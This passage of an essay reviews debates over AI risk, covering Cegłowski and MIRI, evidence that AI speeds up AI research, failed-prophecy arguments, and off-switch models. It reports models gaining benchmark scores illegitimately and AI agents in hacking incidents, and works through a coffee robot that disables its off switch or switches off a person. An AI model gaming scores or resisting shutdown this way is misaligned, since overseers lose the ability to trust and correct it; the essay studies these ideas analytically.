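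His point about customers has held up well, but his point about specification fits today's systems less well. Developers train a language model to predict text and then reward it for good answers, so they never write down a goal for it to maximize. Training raises a score, but the resulting system needn't have that score as its goal. The roommate example is therefore still a fair reason to doubt that intelligence automatically brings ambition, but it gives little reason to assume that ambition won't develop at all.

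### Data and brain surgery

Along with his point about data and simple networks, Cegłowski argued that the only way to improve a trained network is to retrain it on more data. Graves's main answer for MIRI was that starting work early doesn't require superintelligence to be close. That addresses when people should start, but Cegłowski had asked how a machine would improve itself. Graves added in parentheses that the claim about retraining might not be true, but he gave no reasons.

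Cegłowski said that he couldn't find the part of his brain that was good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat until he was the greatest neurosurgeon who ever lived. He argued that brains are too interconnected for that, and that AI may be too. Graves answered that this is an obvious way software might differ from people. He said that a program that finds it can replace multiplications with an operation that takes less computation can patch itself and restart, or copy its code to make a "child". He added that a better learning algorithm would help the program in every new field.

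But more efficient arithmetic makes the same mind faster without making it wiser. Graves more or less admitted this in a footnote, noting that all the computing power in the universe couldn't crack a 2048-bit encryption key by brute force. Six weeks later, *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) offered a more technical critique. It argues that Bostrom's scenario needs an agent that can rapidly get better at predicting its environment by modifying itself, and that a Bayesian model of such an agent reveals important limits.

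Both men turned out to be partly right. Progress came from enormous training runs, as Cegłowski expected, but he was wrong to give algorithms so little credit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, halving it about every nine months. Cegłowski saw retraining as the obstacle to self-improvement, but AI now contributes to its own retraining by helping researchers write the code and run the experiments for the next model. In its answer to Chollet, MIRI had already called self-improvement "only one input" into gains in capability, and noted how fast Go programs had improved without it.

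### String theory for programmers

Graves made the frankest concession in his reply when he answered Cegłowski's charge that AI risk can't be studied by experiment, agreeing that the difficulty of testing was a huge problem. He then listed what MIRI did about it, such as pursuing several approaches at once and choosing problems that would matter for many kinds of system. He also quoted Yudkowsky's advice to work out ideas as if computing power were unlimited, because that makes them simple enough for people to put on a whiteboard and say "Wrong".

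Having colleagues check proofs is a good habit, but it answers a different complaint. Colleagues can find every mistake in a proof without learning whether it describes any real machine, which was Cegłowski's worry. His own opening story supports MIRI, though. The physicists of 1945 could not safely test whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, so they calculated, and he approved. But they knew the relevant laws, and in 2016 there was no comparable theory of minds, so his objection was strong. He had limited it to "current technology", and later experiments on language models have done more to answer it than MIRI did.

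### The other arguments

| Cegłowski's argument | MIRI's reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Wooly definitions: nobody can define intelligence, so nobody knows that it can be maximized | Some abilities are general: the same minds build submarines and particle accelerators | Partly answered |
| Slavic pessimism: people can't build a secure webcam, let alone perfect machine ethics | Agreed, so aim for limited systems that people can correct | Answered |
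| Childhood: a mind needs years among people to develop | A year of data from Britain's health service equals about 50,000 years of one doctor's experience | Partly answered |
| Gilligan's Island: intelligence belongs to civilizations, and a lone genius can't build a boat | Digital minds can copy themselves and share what they learn | Partly answered |
| Grandiosity: believers multiply huge numbers by tiny probabilities | Pivotal times have happened before, and evidence can outweigh a low starting probability | Partly answered |
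| Megalomania: the belief excuses a grab for power | Start advanced AI on modest goals | Partly answered |
| Transhuman voodoo: believers must also accept nanotechnology and immortality | The beliefs cluster, but anyone can hold one without the others | Answered |
| Religion 2.0: the machine is a substitute for God | Medicine and religion both promise healing, and only the arguments and results tell them apart | Partly answered |
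| Comic book ethics: believers see themselves as lone heroes | MIRI wants more researchers and doesn't mind who gets the credit | Answered |
| Simulation fever: believers end up thinking the world is a simulation | Graves doubts that it is, and the question has no bearing on AI safety | Answered |
| Data hunger: believers want to collect everyone's data | Collecting data ethically is a separate question | Partly answered |
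| Incentivizing crazy: outlandish ideas earn respect | Careful thinkers such as Bostrom attract more researchers than Ray Kurzweil does | Partly answered |
| AI cosplay: believers imitate the scheming machine they imagine | They seem no worse than other programmers | Partly answered |
| The alchemists: too little is known about minds to act now | Some mysteries, such as consciousness, may not matter for problem-solving | Partly answered |

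Slavic pessimism is an odd argument for a skeptic, because if people can't build a secure webcam, they will probably build superintelligence badly too, which is what Russell and MIRI fear. Graves's plan to avoid any need for perfection also fits the weak claim better than the strong one, because if there really is only one chance, the method for correcting the machine has to work the first time.

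Many of the other objections are about the people who believe in AI risk. These objections aren't evidence about what a machine would do, but some are still valid criticisms of those people. Cegłowski's favorite example of "AI cosplay" was Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator and now runs OpenAI. Graves replied that people interested in AI alignment were probably typical programmers, but Cegłowski had been talking about the people at the top of the industry.

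### Can the outside view defeat a true idea?

Graves's general complaint about the second half of the talk was that outside-view arguments are too easy to use against unusual ideas that happen to be correct. A useful argument should work better against false claims than true ones. A clown is equally easy to mock whether he says that two and two make four or five, but pointing out a contradiction hurts him only if he says five. Someone taking the outside view would have dismissed the agronomist Norman Borlaug if he had predicted that he would save a billion lives, and would have lost money betting against the Wright brothers.

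The complaint is right that judging by appearances can't tell Borlaug from the many cranks who make similar claims, but it does show how many cranks there are. Suppose that one in a thousand people who announce a world-changing event is right, and that an argument as good as Bostrom's is twenty times as likely to come from someone who is right as from someone who is wrong. Bostrom would then have only about a 2 percent chance of being right. MIRI agreed that people should start with a low probability that they are living at a pivotal time. But Graves held that once he had heard the arguments, he no longer needed to give much weight to whether the speaker looked like a crank.

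This works only for someone who can judge arguments well, and Cegłowski had said that he couldn't. In his twenties he used to drive home through the Vermont woods listening to a radio show about conspiracies, and arrive convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. A listener who is convinced by nine in ten true arguments and eight in ten false ones learns almost nothing from being convinced. Graves did not address this point, though it was Cegłowski's main reason for using the outside view.

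Graves's examples are also poor comparisons for superintelligence. The Wright brothers could fly their plane and Borlaug could grow his wheat in a field, so skeptics who had dismissed them could easily correct the mistake. A warning about superintelligence offers no such test until late. Graves did say that the outside view becomes a fatal flaw when experiments are expensive, but false warnings are also harder to expose in those cases. Past predictions of doom do have a track record that can be checked. The outside view is a reason to demand good evidence of a danger, but Graves is right that it can't show that the danger is unreal.

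### Five beliefs that could have changed Graves's mind

At the end of his reply, Graves listed five beliefs and said he would be "much more sympathetic" to Cegłowski's arguments if he stopped holding any of them. Nearly ten years later, there is some evidence to check those beliefs against.

The first is that a mind can grow in power without growing in benevolence. This is only a claim about what is possible, and nothing since 2017 has made it less plausible. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions several hacking incidents involving autonomous AI agents earlier in 2026, so greater ability has not reliably brought good behavior.

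The second belief is that, other things being equal, more computational ability leads to more power. Software security is a good test because breaking into a computer takes no physical strength. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI thought the model risky enough to restrict it to approved customers. This belief has held up, though finding flaws in Firefox is weak evidence about whether the same ability would bring political or military power.

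The fourth is that there are strong economic incentives to build autonomous agents that approximately maximize the objectives people give them. The incentive to build agents is now clear. PYMNTS also reports that Meta sells a cheap model for repetitive agent work, at ten cents per million input tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads). It is less clear whether companies want maximizers, since customers mostly want an agent to finish a task and then stop. But training can produce something like maximizing without anyone asking for it. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarizes results from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers threw out at least 16 percent of the runs that had counted as successes, because the models had achieved their scores illegitimately.

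Graves's fifth belief has held up worst. Graves thought that empathy and moral restraint depend partly on special features of the human brain, so a general problem solver without empathy would be simpler to build than one with it. The most general systems anyone has built learned from human writing, and they picked up a good deal of moral reasoning without anyone having to build it in separately. They may not feel anything, and good moral reasoning in conversation doesn't guarantee restraint in action. But Graves's prediction about which kind of system would be easier to build now looks doubtful.

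### Does AI speed up AI research?

The remaining belief, third on the list, is that more computational ability helps with self-improvement, and that the resulting feedback loop could have "doubling times closer to weeks than to years", though Graves didn't say what would double. Of the five, this belief matters most to the dispute because it restates Cegłowski's sixth premise and adds a timescale.

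Much of the early evidence came from asking people how much AI helped them. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that people estimated AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2 and their speed by a factor of 3. They put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR itself gave reasons to doubt the size of these estimates. The same month, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

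Anthropic had its own reason for wanting better evidence. Its researchers argued in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude was leading a little over a quarter of its AI research and development work (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

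If AI does a quarter of the work and the rest takes as long as before, though, the whole project gets only modestly faster. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Anthropic ran into it as Claude wrote more of the company's code and human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

#### When a feedback loop sustains itself

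Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong the loop would have to be to keep accelerating by itself. They use elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 percent change in another. Better algorithms affect the discovery of further algorithms in two ways. They can make the next discovery easier or harder to find, and they make AI more capable, which helps with the research. The total effect is

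E = (direct effect of algorithms on discovery) + (effect of algorithms on AI capability) × (effect of AI capability on discovery).

If the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stay fixed, progress speeds up when E is above 1 and fizzles out when E is below 1. With constant elasticities, a loop with E below 1 still amplifies progress as long as those inputs keep growing. The steady rate of progress is then the rate the growing inputs would produce without the loop, divided by 1 − E. An E of 0.5 would double that rate, and an E of 0.9 would multiply it by ten.

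To test this against data, they measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimated that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 percent, well short of that threshold, though they think the number is rising. The estimate also depends on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, a kind of evidence METR distrusts.

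#### The inside investigation

From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic from the inside, reviewing test scores for unreleased models and data on training, and interviewing staff. The Indian Express reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI and gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times for the overall speed-up.

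Staff who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. The gap between 12 and 1.9 is a good reason not to rely on such estimates. It may also reflect Amdahl's law, since speeding up just over half of the work twelvefold and leaving the rest unchanged would make the whole about 1.9 times as fast.

These figures have weaknesses. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Diario Popular adds that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended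 the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell by exactly how much.

Anthropic's position shifted within three months. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. In August it said that its research was significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 9 November Anthropic published an assessment that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had not met the doubling threshold, "though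 this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based this claim on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress.

Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had an interest in its technology looking powerful. Tech Trenches' skeptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside the company can check the delay Anthropic later announced to its next training run. METR's access makes the acceleration itself harder to dismiss as marketing, but outsiders still have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they can't see.

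#### Weeks, months or years

If the pace of progress is what doubles, the evidence suggests a doubling time much longer than weeks. A pace that doubled every seven weeks would be more than 150 times as fast after a year. METR found roughly one doubling over a year, and even the top of its range is a threefold increase.

Other measures come closer to Graves's number. METR also tracks the length of tasks that AI models complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to Metavert, that length has doubled about every 129 days, or roughly 18 weeks, since 2023. But much of this growth came from human researchers and larger computers, so it isn't the doubling time of a self-improvement loop. Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity doubled within a few months, which is nearer to what Graves meant but rests on the weakest evidence.

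*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also models the delay before a gain in capability speeds up research, since developers first have to evaluate, train and deploy the next system. If a round takes three months, doubling every three weeks would require each round to multiply research productivity about twentyfold. With six-week rounds, fourfold would be enough. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, so rounds may be getting short, although the delay could be longer if the projects overlapped.

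People who expect the worst read the same evidence differently. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns, and says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Cunningham and colleagues are more cautious because computing power for experiments, electricity or money could still run short. Cunningham works at METR, so the disagreement is not between insiders and outsiders.

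The sixth premise in Cegłowski's talk is much more plausible now than when he spoke in Zagreb, because AI has begun to speed up AI research. It does so mostly as an assistant to people, though, and companies still have to train each new model from data. Graves was right that a feedback loop would form, but his timescale of "weeks" is still a forecast, so the objection is only partly answered.

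## Arguments from track record: failed prophecies and Scott Alexander's replies

Before Graves forecast a feedback loop that doubles in weeks, many people had warned that some technology was about to get out of hand, and most of the disasters they predicted never happened. Cegłowski compared belief in superintelligence to a religion, but many skeptics prefer to compare it to these earlier warnings, because anyone can look up whether they came true.

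### The objection in its best form

Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about society and industry, gave a careful recent version of the objection in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* in April 2026. He argues that the Western public began to fear only after the First World War that technology would destroy civilization. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilization, mainly through air attack. Bombers did flatten whole cities in that war, but within about a decade Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki had more people than before. Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed around 7 percent of Europe's population, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War, when armies fought with pikes and muskets.

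In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard popularized the idea of "cobalt bombs", which would spread fallout that stayed lethal for years. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted mass starvation in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) also warned of exhausted mines and poisonous pollution. People later feared nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks the sun, and then a planet too hot to live on. The public added AI to these fears after ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

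Landau-Taylor thinks these fears spread in much the same way each time. Intellectuals describe a process that would destroy civilization if it went far enough, and their logic is usually sound. Some of them then vividly describe it happening within a decade or two, on much shakier assumptions. He thinks this step from "possible in principle" to "soon" is always the mistake. Activists, journalists and novelists drop the caveats. After twenty or thirty years most people lose interest, and nobody announces that the catastrophe is no longer expected.

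Landau-Taylor's argument is better than the usual version because he doesn't conclude that AI is safe. He says that people should judge each forecast on its technical merits, and that technology's power to destroy has kept growing since 1918. He asks readers to remember how much demand there is for stories of doom, and to insist on an argument with no missing steps.

But his list includes several dangers that people dealt with after being warned. Landau-Taylor himself says that most wealthy countries mandated pollution controls in the 1970s, and that substitutes replaced the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. Nobody knows how close the world would have come to the prophesied barren wasteland without those laws. Nuclear winter is different because it was forecast to follow a large nuclear war, and there hasn't been one.

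The world's survival is also weaker evidence than it looks. A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested imagining a billion worlds, some of which face a danger that could end them. People in every surviving world can say that theirs has never ended, so survival tells them little about whether they face such a danger. The record of smaller disasters is more informative. If technologies that can kill everyone were common, there should also be many that killed a tenth of humanity, and there aren't.

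### Coffee and the millennium bug

Other skeptics have made the point more briefly. Yann LeCun compared fears of AI doom to fears about coffee, according to the blogger algon33. In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker gives the example of the Y2K bug. Programmers had stored years as two digits, and many people expected banks, power stations and aircraft to fail on 1 January 2000, but very little went wrong.

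Y2K is a disputed example of a failed prophecy, because programmers spent years repairing the software. Readers discussing the coffee argument on Astral Codex Ten complained that people remember averted disasters as humiliations for the experts who warned of them. But one reader who had expected serious damage pointed out that roughly half of small businesses had done nothing to prepare, and they were fine too. Another suggested that those businesses used standard programs that the vendors had already fixed. Y2K was probably a real fault whose consequences some people exaggerated, so it doesn't clearly support either side.

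### Alexander's attempts to make sense of the coffee argument

Alexander's 2024 Astral Codex Ten post *Desperately Trying to Fathom the Coffeepocalypse Argument* answered an online thread that described old fears about coffee and inferred that AI would be safe too. He first replied that people have also worried about things that then happened. He compared the argument to saying that because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut were fish, AI is a kind of fish. He then looked for an interpretation of the argument that made sense.

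The argument from failed prophecies may have meant that most technologies don't go wrong, but people also cite overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. Or it may have meant that the world never ends, so prophets of doom have a terrible record. Alexander replied that those two prophecies were about mass death rather than extinction, and that prophecies of mass death have often come true, as with the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because a disaster can happen without anyone predicting it, and hardly anyone foresaw the Black Death or AIDS. The war is his best example, but Baldwin and others who predicted it also greatly overestimated what it would do.

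Alexander then noticed that he had once liked a similar argument from his own side, Russell's story about Rutherford and the chain reaction. A hostile reader could paraphrase it as "at least one thing was possible, so superintelligence is possible", which is no better than the coffee argument. This led him to ask what either argument could achieve.

One possibility was that the argument offered an existence proof, a single case showing that confident people can be wrong. Alexander thought this could refute only someone who claimed to be completely certain, which few people do. One person winning the lottery, for example, doesn't give others a reason to be more hopeful about their own tickets.

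Alexander also considered whether the coffee story triggers a heuristic. It might remind people of the panics over marijuana and violent video games, and of how often such worries come to nothing. But he could list dangers that people had worried about too little, including tobacco, leaded gasoline and OxyContin. To use the heuristic, a skeptic would have to show that needless panics are more common than ignored dangers. Russell would likewise have to show that people who call something impossible are wrong more often than right. Alexander thought that nobody had done this and that it might be impossible in principle. He admitted that demanding such evidence would eliminate over 90 percent of public argument.

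Finally, Alexander considered whether coffee might be one small piece of evidence among many, as good tanks are one reason to expect an army to win. He decided that this depends on how the example was found. Someone looking for reasons why Russia will win will always find one, so hearing it should change almost nobody's mind. An example from an unbiased survey would count for a little. Coffee was hardly chosen at random, and Landau-Taylor's longer list is weaker evidence for the same reason, since he was writing about apocalypses that failed.

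Alexander ended by saying that he still didn't know what people who make the argument are thinking. Some of his readers offered better explanations. One suggested as a rule of thumb that most threats don't materialize when the person warning of them gains from being believed. This is a sensible rule for judging a salesman, and AI companies do profit when people think their products are powerful. Another reader took the argument as a reminder that high-status people often panic about things they hardly understand, but noted that this doesn't explain why AI scientists such as Russell and Geoffrey Hinton are worried.

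### Alarms that were partly right

Alexander added in a footnote that the old fears about coffee weren't foolish. Kings had worried that coffeehouses would breed revolution, and coffeehouse organizing contributed to the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution. The blogger algon33 extended the point to other technologies. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did make people worse at memorizing long poems. Algon33 also claimed that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works, which is much more contentious.

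Algon33 concludes that the alarmists were right about many of the harms but wrong about the overall result, because the benefits were larger. This helps people who worry about AI by making past alarmists look more perceptive, but it also suggests that alarmists tend to foresee the right kind of change and overestimate its size. If so, a warning of extinction might be a good reason to expect serious disruption but a poor reason to expect extinction.

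Alexander agrees that technology has usually been worth the risk, but he argued on Astral Codex Ten that nobody should stake everything on a bet, even a great one. A society that tries ten risky technologies can learn from the ones that fail, as long as somebody survives each failure. A long run of good results therefore justifies more bets of the same kind, but not a bet that would end humanity if it failed.

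### A worked example

Alexander was right that nobody has a proper count of alarms, but made-up numbers can show what a count would do. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2 in every 100 comparable alarms came true. Suppose also that the evidence for danger from AI is of a kind that turns up ten times as often with real dangers as with false alarms. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, says to multiply the starting odds by ten:

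2 : 98 becomes 20 : 98, and 20 / (20 + 98) ≈ 17 percent.

Suppose both true alarms came with evidence this good, and so did about 10 of the 98 false ones. Someone who hears such an alarm is then facing one of about 12 cases, of which 2 are real.

This gives the skeptic considerable support. Even with good evidence, there is still an 83 percent chance of a false alarm, and anyone who ignored the track record would be far too confident. But a 17 percent chance of catastrophe falls within the range that Alexander said most people in AI safety accept, and is more than enough to justify preparing.

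The strong claim needs much more evidence. Raising the probability from 2 percent to 95 percent would take evidence about 930 times more likely if the danger is real than if it is a false alarm, and arguments about machines that don't exist yet can hardly be that reliable. The failed-prophecy objection therefore fails against the weak claim, but it is a serious reason to doubt the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares.

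### Which alarms count as comparable

The weak point in the example is the figure of 2 percent, which depends on what AI is compared with. Alexander showed this in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). One person could say that none of the hundred major inventions since agriculture killed humanity, so the rate is about 0 percent. Another could say that a more intelligent species has succeeded an older one about a dozen times, as when *Homo erectus* followed *Homo habilis*, and wiped it out each time, so the rate is about 100 percent. People on LessWrong call this "reference class tennis".

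Zero and 100 percent are too extreme for samples this small, so the table uses Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. The last column applies the same tenfold evidence as before.

| What AI is compared with | Starting chance of disaster | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A hundred inventions, none fatal to humanity | 1% | 9% |
| Alarms of which 2 in 100 came true (illustrative) | 2% | 17% |
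| Warnings of which half came true (illustrative) | 50% | 91% |
| A dozen successor species, all fatal to the older one | 93% | 99% |

The answer depends far more on the choice of comparison than on the evidence, and no choice is neutral. Most inventions had no goals of their own, and the few that made people nervous, such as trains, mostly raised fears of local harms. Victorian doctors speculated that the motion of a train could drive passengers insane, a far smaller harm than human extinction.

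Alexander's comparison to successor species is weaker than he makes it sound. Nobody designed *Homo erectus*, and the fossil record doesn't show that it killed off *Homo habilis*. An older species can also disappear by evolving into a newer one. But he was right about his main point, that anyone can pick a reference class that suits them. People have to argue about what AI is like to settle whether it is more like a steam engine or a rival species, so the outside view can't replace the inside view here.

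### Warnings that come too early

Skeptics also say that AI safety advocates have a bad record of their own, because they raised alarms about models that turned out to be harmless. Alexander replied in an essay that the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) released that December. He imagined a doctor whose patient wants to take an experimental drug. The doctor warns against 100 mg, then 250 mg, then 500 mg, and each time the patient takes it and is fine. The patient calls the doctor a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander concludes that "maybe this thing that will happen eventually will happen now" isn't a failed prediction.

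According to readers who quoted the essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander applied this to the amount of computation developers use to train AI models. Critics said that safety advocates had worried about models trained with 10²³ operations and then 10²⁴, had been wrong both times, and were now worrying about 10²⁵. When one reader asked for an example of a falsified prediction, another said they had assumed there were plenty but had no idea where to find them. One comment thread isn't a thorough search, but critics often confuse requesting safety checks on models above a certain size with predicting that the next model will be a disaster.

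The best question from readers was when the doctor should give up. Alexander had used Fidel Castro as an example. Commentators kept wrongly expecting Castro to die, but that was no reason to think him immortal, and at 90 his chance of dying in a given year still matched the life tables. If he had reached 150, everyone would have had to reconsider. Another reader worked out the case of someone who is 99 percent sure that an event will happen in the next 1,000 days, with each day equally likely. After 500 days without the event, they should still be 98 percent sure, but after 990 they should be only about 50 percent sure.

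The same numbers also support Alexander. The chance that the event happens on the first day is about 0.1 percent. After 990 quiet days, the chance that it happens the next day is about 5 percent. So the person should be more worried about tomorrow, even though they should be less sure that the event will ever happen. A skeptic who dismisses the 990 failed warnings and an advocate who is unusually nervous on day 991 can both be reasoning correctly.

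It isn't obvious how to apply this to AI. Life tables gave the odds of Castro dying at each age, but nobody knows by what date, or at what scale of training, a dangerous model should have appeared if the danger were real. Landau-Taylor complains that Yudkowsky deliberately avoids giving dates, which means no missed date can count against him. The drug example also assumes what is in dispute. Every drug is poisonous at some dose, but many skeptics doubt that any amount of computation would make AI lethal. Alexander's reply works against people who treat a string of safe releases as proof of safety, but advocates still need to say what would lower their own estimates of the risk.

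### Chiang, Cowen and the charge of misrepresentation

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued on BuzzFeed that Silicon Valley billionaires imagine a ruthless superintelligence because they are ruthless capitalists themselves, and have made "a devil in their own image". Alexander answered in 2018 in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He agreed that a corporation and a superintelligence might both pursue a goal while ignoring everything else people care about, but he didn't see how that resemblance made superintelligence unreal. He joked that, by the same method, black holes are a projection by superstar physicists who suck up their universities' money. He also said Chiang had the history wrong, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky had developed the theory before Silicon Valley took it up. Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the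 point, because Chiang was mainly warning about capitalism. Others noticed that Chiang did make a direct argument, that the idea of superintelligence is so vague it could just as well be a benevolent genie. When a reader pointed out that Alexander hadn't answered Chiang directly, Alexander said he would reply if Chiang got around to making an argument about AI itself.

Tyler Cowen, an economist who writes the blog Marginal Revolution, argued in 2023 that nobody had foreseen what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, and that nobody can foresee what AI will do. He wrote that existential risk was a distant possibility, like every other future people might imagine. Alexander called this the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy," the inference that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. He argued that if a starship a hundred miles long were approaching Earth, nobody would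 know what it was going to do, and nobody would find that reassuring. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want and giving each a 1 percent chance would not make the danger small, he argued, because the list could be any length. Alexander put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 33 percent, and asked Cowen for his number.

Cowen called the post a "gross misrepresentation" in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links*. He said that Alexander had ignored his critical point, that AI was going to happen anyway, and had left out competition with China. He complained that Alexander hadn't engaged with historical reasoning or with Knightian uncertainty, which nobody can sensibly express as a probability. Cowen thought that people couldn't do much more to make AI safe until they had seen more of it.

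The complaint is about half right. In the passages Alexander quoted at length, Cowen does go from "no one can foresee those futures" to the advice that AGI risk "should not impress you very much". That inference is bad, and Alexander refuted it. But Cowen had given other reasons for going ahead, mainly that nobody could turn back. Alexander quoted his line that society had already taken the plunge, and answered it with a joke about how good America is at strangling innovation. Knightian uncertainty also bears directly on Alexander's demand for a number, since someone who thinks the chance can't be measured has a principled reason not to give one. But that person still has to decide what to do, and refusing to name a probability doesn't make the risk small.

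The points about China and inevitability are different because, even if true, they give no reason to think that AI is safe. Someone could accept both and still put the danger at 33 percent. Cowen mostly argued about what people could do, while Alexander mostly argued about how worried they should be.

In these exchanges, Alexander usually found a bad inference that the skeptic really had drawn and showed that it was bad, but he tended to leave the skeptic's other reasons alone. His coffee essay is the fairest of the replies because he tried several readings of the argument and tested it against his own side, though its target was an online thread. Landau-Taylor's later version is harder to answer in the same way, since he already agrees that a list of failed prophecies can't show whether the next one is false. He asks for a complete argument that the danger is real and close.

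## Would a machine resist being switched off? What the theory shows

Landau-Taylor asked for an argument with no missing steps. Many skeptics doubt one step, that a machine would resist being switched off. Besides offering analogies, proponents have built simplified mathematical models of a machine with an off switch and worked out when the machine would do better by leaving the switch alone.

### Instincts that nobody installed

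Animals try to survive and fight over rank because ancestors that did so left more offspring. Skeptics argue that machines, which have no such ancestors, will try to survive or dominate only if somebody builds that in. Pinker wrote that AI takeover stories project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. LeCun said there was no reason for AI systems to have self-preservation instincts or jealousy, and that they would have such destructive emotions only if people put them there.

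Russell quotes both of them and replies that even if we leave the instincts out, a machine will acquire self-preservation as a subgoal of "any objective we do build in". He sums this up with the slogan that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

That reply is the argument from instrumental convergence. The orthogonality thesis is the answer to a different hope, that a clever enough machine would realize its goal was foolish and pick a better one. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) also rejects that hope. Russell gives the example of a self-driving car, which won't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 just because it becomes a better driver.

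*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes two versions of the thesis. Under the weak version, for nearly any pairing of intelligence and goal, there is some environment where that pairing is possible. Under the strong version, nearly any pairing is possible in every environment. The car supports the weak version, which is enough to refute the idea that intelligence guarantees good goals. But a company that trains a system on human writing and sells it will get some goals far more often than others, and the thesis doesn't help predict which.

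### The coffee robot

Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch a cup of coffee, and it always succeeds if it stays on. There is a 10 percent chance somebody will switch it off on the way. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it succeeds 90 percent of the time. If it disables the switch first, it succeeds 100 percent of the time, unless disabling the switch itself makes it fail, for example by damaging its wiring or delaying it until the café has closed.

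Disabling the switch is therefore the better plan if it lowers the chance of success by less than 10 percentage points. At a cost of 4 points, the robot succeeds 96 percent of the time instead of 90. More generally, let p be the chance that somebody switches the robot off, q its chance of success if it stays on, and c the cost of disabling the switch. Leaving the switch alone succeeds with probability (1 − p)q and disabling it succeeds with probability q − c, so disabling wins when

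c < p × q.

A robot that succeeds half the time when it stays on would disable the switch only if the penalty for doing so were below 5 points.

This robot's incentive to protect itself follows from its goal and the 10 percent, so nobody has to give it a fear of death. That refutes the claim that a machine would have no reason at all to protect itself unless someone built one in. The size of the incentive, however, depends entirely on p and c. If nobody is likely to touch the switch, or if the robot would have to get through a locked door to reach it, the same goal gives the robot a reason to leave the switch alone and get the coffee.

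### LeCun, Russell and Bengio in 2019

In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published an article called "Don't Fear the Terminator" on Scientific American's blog, arguing that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a drive to dominate. Russell objected in a public Facebook discussion that Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, also joined.

Russell described a simple problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best plan always includes pressing the button. Russell regarded this as simple mathematics, and he was right, but the result holds for every chance above zero only because pressing the button doesn't reduce the robot's reward.

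Bengio pressed LeCun for a response, and LeCun gave five reasons not to worry:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has any reason to stay on.
- Designers would put safeguards into the objective.
- Designers would also keep a way to add new safeguards when something unforeseen went wrong.
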